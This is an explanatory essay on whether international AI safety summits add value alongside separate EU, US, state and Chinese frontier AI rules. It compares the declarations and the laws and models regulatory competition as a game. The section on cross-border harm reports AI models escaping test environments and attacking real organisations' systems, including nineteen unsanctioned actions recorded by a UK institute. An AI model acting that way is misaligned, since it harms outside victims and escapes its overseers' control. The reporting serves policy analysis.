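# Do international AI safety summits add value when the United States, the European Union and China regulate AI separately?

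## What are the AI summits, and what have they agreed?

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, AI companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Meetings in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026) followed, and Switzerland will host a fifth in Geneva in June 2027. Each host chooses the theme, and the name has changed with it, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

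The summits produce non-binding commitments from governments and companies, which no court or regulator can enforce (lawyers also call these "soft law"). Over the same years, the United States, the European Union and China have each made their own enforceable rules for AI. The value of the summits therefore depends on what they contribute beyond what those three would have done anyway.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

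The British government held the first summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to a joint declaration. The United States and China both signed, as did India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined a year later.

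*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, defines frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because that threshold rises as the technology improves, a model that counted as frontier in 2023 no longer does. The signatories worried about deliberate misuse and loss of human control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

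They then set themselves an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing policies in each country in response. The signatories accepted that approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so they assumed separate national regulation in the founding text of the series. The governments at Bletchley never set out to write a single world rulebook, and it would be unfair to judge the summits as a failed attempt at one.

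On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, this time without China, met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) statement records that the governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders test frontier models before and after release. Britain set up the first AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and researches their risks. The countries also backed an international scientific report on frontier AI, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner.

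Some participants wanted to go much further. Their proposals, listed in the UK government's summary, included that voluntary commitments should eventually be given a legal basis, and that governments might in some circumstances presume a model dangerous until it was shown to be safe. Participants agreed to return to these ideas at later summits, but no summit declaration since has included the presumption of danger.

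### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-chaired the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced state agreements at two levels, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published together as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU, the same eleven parties that had joined the testing session at Bletchley, signed the Seoul Declaration. In an annex, they stated their ambition to form an international network for the science of AI safety. When the UK government announced the agreement, it noted that the United States, Japan and Singapore had already followed Britain in creating AI safety institutes.

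On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. China attended the ministerial meeting but signed neither text, as the regulatory news service MLex reported in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

The ministers' statement is still the most specific government text on severe risk from any of the summits. The ministers warned that a model might give meaningful help to non-state actors trying to make or use chemical or biological weapons, or might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify risk thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk, set in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. They aimed to have proposals ready for consideration before the next summit, in France, but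 that summit's statement contains no thresholds.

Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, made their own promises in Seoul, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu signed even though the Chinese government signed nothing at the summit. Each company's central promise was to publish a safety framework by the time of the French summit, according to the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents. A safety framework is a company's public policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. The AI evaluation nonprofit METR counted four more signatories by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

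### Paris, February 2025

The Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 was larger than the earlier ones, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, including several dozen heads of state. In *France's AI Action Summit*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote that President Emmanuel Macron deliberately shifted the focus from managing risk to adopting AI and investing in it. France announced more than €109 billion of investment commitments at the summit. CSIS also judged that the larger crowd made consensus much harder to reach.

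Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed the final statement. The United States and the United Kingdom declined, for different reasons. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address harder questions about national security. American officials reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

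*AI Action Summit* (2025), the copy of the statement published by Digital Watch, lists the signatories' priorities as wider access to AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability and cooperation on governance. In line with these priorities, nine countries launched a platform for public interest AI, and the signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. Only one short paragraph covered safety. In it, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", roughly meaning false and manipulated content. The text no longer mentioned catastrophic harm, biological weapons or loss of control.

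Those subjects still came up outside the main summit. Bengio's group had published the first full International AI Safety Report a week earlier, and he and others discussed loss of control at some of the roughly 100 side events. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Some European officials were so disappointed with the results that they told CSIS they were considering asking for no further summits.

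### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the first summit in the Global South. Fortune reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) that many people hoped the summit would help middle powers shape AI's development, so that the benefits would not all go to a handful of American and Chinese companies. Fortune called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

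Published counts of who joined the New Delhi Declaration differ because governments kept joining after the summit closed. The Indian news agency IANS, in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), reported 88 endorsements on 21 February and 91 three days later. The official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and a United Nations agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The countries include the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Russia and Iran.

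The declaration has seven themes, which the Indian hosts called chakras: human skills, social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. Under most of them the endorsers "take note of" or "recognize" a new charter, platform or set of principles, which promises nothing. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in about two pages. Separately, organisations at the summit made two voluntary pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which kept the word "frontier" from earlier summits but concerned AI's usefulness. One is to gather evidence of how people use AI, and the other is to test how well systems work in different languages and cultures. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* describes the second as a joint effort to build test data for under-represented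 languages.

Among the three big regulating powers, only the EU has endorsed every one of the main state texts.

| Text | Endorsers | US | EU | China | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU at the summit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (2024) | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
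| Paris statement (2025) | 61 countries and regional blocs | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### From severe risks to access and investment

The United States and China have both endorsed two summit declarations, the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and the New Delhi Declaration in 2026, and the two texts have little in common. The Bletchley Declaration defines frontier AI, describes its dangers in a long paragraph and devotes most of its agenda to it. The New Delhi Declaration does not contain the words "frontier", "risk" or "safety".

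The closest equivalent in the 2026 New Delhi text is a passage on "Secure and Trusted AI", which echoes the 2023 Bletchley text. In 2023 governments wrote that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" and of ways to address them was "especially urgent". In 2026 they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The Bletchley signatories had also placed "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the companies that develop frontier models, whereas the governments in New Delhi recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policy frameworks that enable innovation.

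The Bletchley declaration had already covered the digital divide, help for developing countries and the UN's development goals, so access and development were not new subjects in New Delhi. Between the two declarations, the material on severe risk fell away and the rest grew.

The number of countries involved is probably part of the explanation, since a text that ninety countries can accept is likely to be bland. But Bletchley suggests it isn't the whole explanation, because twenty-eight countries with very different governments, including China and the United States, agreed there on language about catastrophe. The hosts' choices also mattered, as did a change of attitude in Washington, where by 2025 the administration was more worried about "excessive regulation" than about the models.

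### Geneva, June 2027

The fifth summit will take place at Geneva's Palexpo exhibition centre on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists its priorities as AI-driven prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. Safety is therefore back on the programme, at least in terms of how people use AI, but the Swiss announcements of August 2026 do not mention frontier models.

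The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, to help shape the direction of the 2027 Geneva summit and bring in senior participants. It puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) says the government aims to develop partnerships and joint approaches with "a lasting impact beyond the summit". The United Arab Emirates is to host the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo.

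### Outputs and effects

The summits have produced state declarations, company pledges, shared science and testing, and contact between governments. The declarations are the most visible. The pledges include the Seoul commitments and a smaller set from New Delhi. The shared science and testing covers the International AI Safety Report and the network of AI safety institutes. Contact between governments produces few documents. For example, Chinese officials attended the Seoul ministerial meeting but signed nothing, so the meeting produced only contact between China and the other participants.

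A summit's outputs count as effects only if governments or companies would have acted differently without the summit. For example, if a company publishes a safety framework after pledging to do so at a summit, the framework is an effect of the summit only if the company would otherwise have published it later, published a weaker one, or published none.

The test can be hard to apply, as the earliest safety policies show. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published theirs on 27 October 2023, five days before the Bletchley summit and nearly seven months before the Seoul commitments. All seven (with Google signing for DeepMind) were later among the sixteen companies that pledged at Seoul to publish such a policy, which suggests they were pledging to do something they already did. But the British government told Parliament that ministers had used the run-up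 to Bletchley to "work with and encourage" leading companies to publish. Seoul may have added little for these seven companies because Bletchley had already prompted them to publish.

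## What do the United States, the European Union and China already require?

The European Union, China, California and New York have binding rules for companies that develop frontier AI. The US federal government has almost none and relies on voluntary arrangements. The EU regulates powerful models directly, California and New York make large developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, and China regulates services offered to the public, mostly to control the content they produce.

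### The European Union

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It bans some uses of AI, sets requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. The duties in that chapter have applied since 2 August 2025.

Any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation and explain the model's abilities and limits to businesses that build on it. It must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. These duties apply wherever the company is based.

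Models with "systemic risk" carry heavier duties. The Act presumes such a risk once training has used more than 10^25 operations (single arithmetic steps, a rough measure of how much computing went into a model). The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below that line. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It then has four continuing duties:

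- to evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- to assess and reduce systemic risks;
- to record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- to protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack.

The Act does not define how much evaluation is enough. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides much of the detail. It is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they meet the Act. Those that don't must convince the Commission another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

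Under that chapter, a developer must write a safety framework with risk thresholds within four weeks of notifying the Commission. Every signatory must examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. The developer then tests the model, normally using both its own staff and independent evaluators, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. By the day of release, it must give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report that sets out the results and justifies the decision.

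The Code also sets deadlines for the reports that the Act requires "without undue delay". A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

Only the European Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, and it gained its main powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for four months, too short a time to judge how it will use them.

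#### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed some of the Act's rules but not those for frontier developers. According to the National Law Review, the start date for rules on stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and law enforcement, moved back 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products such as toys and medical devices start a year late, on 2 August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk, kept their original dates.

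The delay came about because technical standards and the national bodies that assess compliance were late, according to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Legislators concluded that companies faced a heavier burden than expected.

In some respects the Omnibus made the Act stricter. It banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems whose makers never intended such use, if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate. The new bans began on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. On the same day, the Act's duty to mark output as artificial began to apply to older systems that generate audio, images, video or text. The Omnibus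 also widened the AI Office's exclusive authority over products built on general-purpose models. The office now supervises a chatbot and its underlying model together when both come from the same corporate group, unless a specialised national regulator is responsible.

### The US federal government

Congress has passed no general law on AI, though Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills across both chambers in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Three of the 2026 proposals would have considerably changed the position of frontier developers.

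In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, frontier developers would face audits twice a year. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) followed in July. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes it as potentially the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI.

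The Senate draft went furthest. Its negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, and to let the government block unsafe models. Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state AI laws. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

The federal government instead has a voluntary system centred on cybersecurity. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to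 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the public release may come later still.

The order rules out using this system as the basis for compulsory licensing or approval of new models. It is also weaker than an earlier draft, which had a 90-day window, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Even so, TechTarget asked whether the review will really be voluntary for companies that hold or are bidding for government contracts. The order also addresses only hacking, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but is poor at hacking.

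Some AI companies also cooperate voluntarily with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. In August 2024, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements allow joint research and testing but don't give the Center power to stop a release.

The administration has also tried to limit state regulation of AI. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*). A president cannot repeal state laws by order, so they remain in force unless a court ruling or an act of Congress overrides them.

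### California and New York

The binding American rules for frontier AI come from two states. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version in March 2026, after amendments copied most of California's wording.

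The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

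A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer sets risk thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. If the developer makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

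The company must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases each new frontier model that summarizes its risk assessments and how far outsiders were involved. It must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another schedule it chooses. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident and 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who work on these risks and report serious dangers or violations.

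California sets no minimum safety standard and doesn't require any particular test. A company could publish a framework with weak thresholds and still comply, as long as the framework covered the required subjects and the company followed it. The main pressure for a better framework comes from publicity. A company that breaks the law, including by ignoring its own framework, can be fined at most $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

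New York's version, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, differs in three main ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. Fines for repeat violations reach $3 million. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a statement that identifies the company and its major owners, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the cost of supervision. This requirement is the nearest thing in American law to a register of frontier developers, although the state does not approve individual models.

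The original RAISE Act was tougher, with maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments lowered both, as Morrison Foerster explained in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But New York's rules may still move further from California's, because a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write additional rules, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

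#### Many frontier models may fall below the state threshold

Both state laws depend on the 10^26 threshold, which may already be too high. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less computing than that to train. *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), points to a clarification that Kaplan's comparison includes the later stages of training as well as the first, as the California and New York laws do.

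A company with one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, but its framework, transparency reports and incident reports only have to cover models above that threshold, so a more efficient model with the same abilities can fall outside the law. Anthropic and its competitors publish safety documents for many models anyway, so the public may not notice a difference. But the state could not fine a company for leaving such a model out of its framework or failing to report an incident involving it.

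The EU's lower threshold avoids most of this problem for now. Training compute of 9 × 10^25 operations is nine times the European threshold and just under the American one. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the state's definitions, but the legislature would then have to act on the advice.

### China

China regulates AI through separate rules for particular kinds of service, not a single AI law. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued most of these rules.

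China's most important AI regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, has applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, which in practice includes any general chatbot, its provider must pass a security assessment and register before launch, and must also file details of its algorithm. The regulator can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

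Much of the assessment concerns content. The Interim Measures require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that incites the overthrow of the state. They also address more widely shared concerns such as discrimination, privacy and false information. A technical document from 2024, the forerunner of a national standard that took effect in November 2025, lists 31 types of risk and explains how to test for them. The provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The provider uses another set of harmless questions to check that the model does not refuse too often.

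These tests are more exact than anything in American law, but a model could pass them and still be dangerous by the standards of Bletchley or Seoul, for example because it could evade human control. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and updated in 2025, discusses loss of control and misuse for weapons, but it is guidance and carries no penalties. The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public, so a Chinese developer can build and use a powerful model internally without registering it. California and New York, by contrast, require large developers to report on internal use.

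Two later rules apply more widely. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's hidden data. Since January 2026, the amended Cybersecurity Law has included an article committing the state to support AI research and strengthen ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article gives regulators a firmer basis for future rules but places no specific new duty on developers. The amendments also raised the law's fines for security failures to as much as 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million).

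On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up its work on AI laws and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Such standards could cover development and internal use, which the registration system leaves out.

### One model in three markets

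Suppose a company with $10 billion in annual revenue uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model and launches it as a chatbot in the EU, the United States and mainland China in February 2027. The company is more likely to be Chinese than American, because no leading American developer currently offers its chatbot in mainland China.

The EU's duties begin first. Because the company plans its computing in advance, it knows, perhaps months before training ends, that it will pass 10^25 operations. It then has two weeks to notify the Commission. If any of the development takes place in New York, the company must also have a current disclosure statement there before launch. The US federal government requires nothing, though it would probably welcome early access if the model is good at hacking.

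The company can release the model in the EU and the American states on the day it hands over or publishes its documents, because it doesn't need their approval. In China it has to wait until the regulator accepts its registration, which usually takes months.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test** | Evaluate the model for systemic risks; under the Code, these include weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation | California and New York: whatever the company's own framework promises | Test content against 31 types of risk |
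| **Publish** | Summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of the framework and Model Report where needed to reduce risk | California and New York: safety framework; transparency report by release. California, under a separate law: documentation of training data | Labels on generated content; model name and registration number |
| **Submit to government** | Notification within two weeks; under the Code, framework within five working days of completion and Model Report by release | Federal: optional access for up to 30 days. California and New York: summaries of internal-use risks, normally every three months. New York: ownership statement every two years | Security assessment and registration before launch; algorithm filing within ten working days after launch |
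| **Report incidents** | Without undue delay; under the Code, 2 to 15 days | California: 15 days. New York: 72 hours. Both: 24 hours if life is in immediate danger | Serious cybersecurity incidents: generally within four hours |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of turnover, here $300 million; withdrawal of the model | California: $1 million per violation. New York: $1 million, then $3 million | 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law; suspension of the service |

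The incident deadlines in the table are not strictly comparable, because each jurisdiction defines an incident differently. The penalties are easier to compare, and for this company the largest European fine is 300 times the largest Californian fine for a single violation. The EU and China can both threaten to cut off access to their markets, which is probably a stronger incentive than either fine.

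### Which duties overlap and which conflict

The rules of the EU, California and New York overlap most. All three expect a large developer to have a safety framework with risk thresholds, safeguards, security for the model itself and a plan for incidents. One well-written framework could probably satisfy all three, partly because legislators in California and New York wrote into law what leading companies were already doing and had promised at the Seoul summit to do. The EU and California also make developers publish information about their training data. California does so through an older law, which the legislature summarises at the start of Senate Bill No. 53.

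The main difference is who reads the documents. California and New York require the company to publish its framework, with redactions for trade secrets and security, and leave the public to judge it. Under the European Code, the AI Office gets the full version and the public may get only a summary. The approaches are complementary because outsiders can compare the published frameworks, while the AI Office can check the details and demand changes.

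China overlaps with the EU mainly on labelling, as both want AI-generated content to carry marks that machines can detect. It has little in common with either the EU or the American states on severe risks.

Several duties exist in only one of the three jurisdictions. Only the EU requires a copyright policy. Only the American states require regular reports on the risks of internal use, and only New York requires developers to disclose who owns them. Only China requires registration before a public launch and tests the political content of a model's answers.

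Direct conflicts, where obeying one law means breaking another, are harder to find. A company can run one version of a model that refuses political questions in China and another that answers them in Europe. Secrecy is a more serious problem. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official permission. If the AI Office counts as such a body, a Chinese developer could need Beijing's approval before giving the Office documents it requested. An American developer might have a similar problem if the US government's classified tests revealed something important about its model, because it could not freely include a classified result in its European Model Report.

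The most intense legal conflict is currently between the U.S. federal government and the states. California's law does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. A federal act like the drafts of 2026 could therefore remove the only binding American rules on frontier AI. Whether it replaced them with stronger rules would depend on which draft Congress chose.

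Even where the duties match, a filing in one jurisdiction usually does not satisfy another's requirements. California and New York can both accept an incident report made under an equivalent federal rule, but neither law has a similar provision for foreign rules, so a report to the EU's AI Office does not satisfy California's reporting requirement.

These laws also affect how much a summit pledge adds. A large American developer that pledges today to publish a safety framework is promising what California already requires, at least for the developer's largest models. No law requires such a framework from a Chinese developer that serves only its home market, so the same pledge would add much more there.

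## Which problems do separate national rules leave unsolved?

Most differences between national AI laws do little harm. A country can set its own rules on copyright or political content without making its neighbours less safe, and a company can usually follow several sets of rules at once. Coordination is worthwhile only for problems that a government cannot solve through its own laws. Four problems may qualify: harm that crosses borders, fear of falling behind a rival with laxer rules, tests and reports that don't match across countries, and states that cannot assess advanced models themselves.

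### Harm that crosses borders

In 2026 AI models from several companies escaped their test environments and entered the systems of real organisations. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic said that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In September Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The UK government's AI Security Institute also recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions against real systems or people across ten test runs (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

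In such a case, the developer and the victim may be in different countries. The developer's government can inspect the laboratory but may see none of the damage. The victim's government has more reason to act but may know nothing until the developer tells it.

The European Commission has tried to deal with the problem alone. In October, about three months after OpenAI's disclosure, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. According to people who spoke to Bloomberg, it wanted to know, among other things, whether the breaches had affected any organisation in the EU. The Commission has the widest legal powers of any regulator over frontier models, but it was still finding this out. Stanciuc wrote on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

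The Commission's legal powers are also in dispute. Euronews reported that the inquiry raised doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026), and Constantin also found lawyers contesting the Act's reach (*‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The Act exempts research. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company places a product on the market. The Commission answers that a developer's duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". It has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an earlier escape, in May.

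A summit would not have solved either of these European problems. EU legislators can clarify their own law, and the Commission can punish a developer that fails to report. Countries without such a regulator are worse off, because no developer has to tell them anything. They would benefit if the developer's home government promised to pass on warnings. National cyber-emergency teams already exchange warnings through networks such as the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, so keeping that promise might not require a new institution. But a home government can pass on only what it knows, which depends on its own reporting rules.

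### Fear of losing ground to a laxer rival

Safeguards take time and money. A government that wants them may still hesitate to require them, because companies in a country with looser rules could release their models sooner. Economists call it regulatory competition when governments adjust their rules to keep or attract business. The fear is that this leads to a race to the bottom, which the EU's representative warned of at a UN meeting in July 2026 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

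Companies also seem to worry about losing ground if they slow down alone. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. Each company would have less need for the others' agreement if it could slow down without falling behind.

The problem can be modeled as a game in which two states, A and B, each decide whether to require safeguards from their AI developers. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

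| | B requires safeguards | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A requires safeguards** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A does not** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Let p be the probability A assigns to B requiring safeguards. If A requires them, it gets 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which averages 4p. If A does not, it gets 3 with probability p and 2 otherwise, which averages 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. A therefore does better by requiring safeguards when 4p > 2 + p, or p > 2/3.

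Both states prefer joint safeguards to any other outcome, but either may skip them if it doubts that the other will require them. If A thinks there is a 0.5 chance that B will require safeguards, A's average payoff is 2 from requiring them and 2.5 from skipping them, so A skips them. If A's interests stay the same but its estimate rises to 0.8, the average payoff is 3.2 from requiring safeguards and 2.8 from skipping them, so A requires them.

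Talk between the two states can raise p if it is credible. But a state planning to skip safeguards still wants its rival to adopt them, because it then gets 3 instead of 2, so it has a motive to promise safeguards whatever it intends to do. A law that the rival can read, or an inspection by outsiders, is therefore better evidence than a declaration.

Now suppose that skipping safeguards while the rival requires them is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the first company to release a powerful model captures most of the market. The average value of skipping becomes 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Requiring safeguards is better only if 4p > 2 + 3p, which means p > 2, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Reassurance alone cannot solve this problem, known as the prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by skipping, whatever it expects of the other. Both end up with 2 when they could have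 had 4.

A penalty can make requiring safeguards the better choice. If a state that skips safeguards loses an amount c, its average payoff from skipping falls to 2 + 3p − c, where p is the chance that its rival requires them. Requiring safeguards is better when p > 2 − c. A penalty of 0.5 is too small to help, because p would have to exceed 1.5 and a probability cannot exceed 1. With a penalty of 1.5, p only has to exceed one half. With a penalty above 2, requiring safeguards is better even for a state that is certain its rival will skip them. Talks that raise a state's confidence in its rival can therefore change its choice only when the penalty is between 1 and 2.

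Once safeguards are in domestic law, a company that ignores them risks a fine or the loss of a market, and a government that wants to drop them has to repeal the law in public. An international forum can then help each government believe that the others' laws are real and enforced. On this view, summits and national laws support each other, and a summit with no law behind it may achieve nothing.

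The game is a simplified illustration. It treats a state and its companies as one player, although governments write the rules and companies pay the fines. Real payoffs are unequal, and many countries that bear part of the risk have no frontier developers. Safeguards can also be partial. The two states play only once, whereas governments that expect to deal with each other for years may keep their word to avoid retaliation. The game also assumes that both states prefer joint safeguards to none. A government that thinks the dangers are exaggerated has different payoffs, and learning its rival's intentions may not change its choice.

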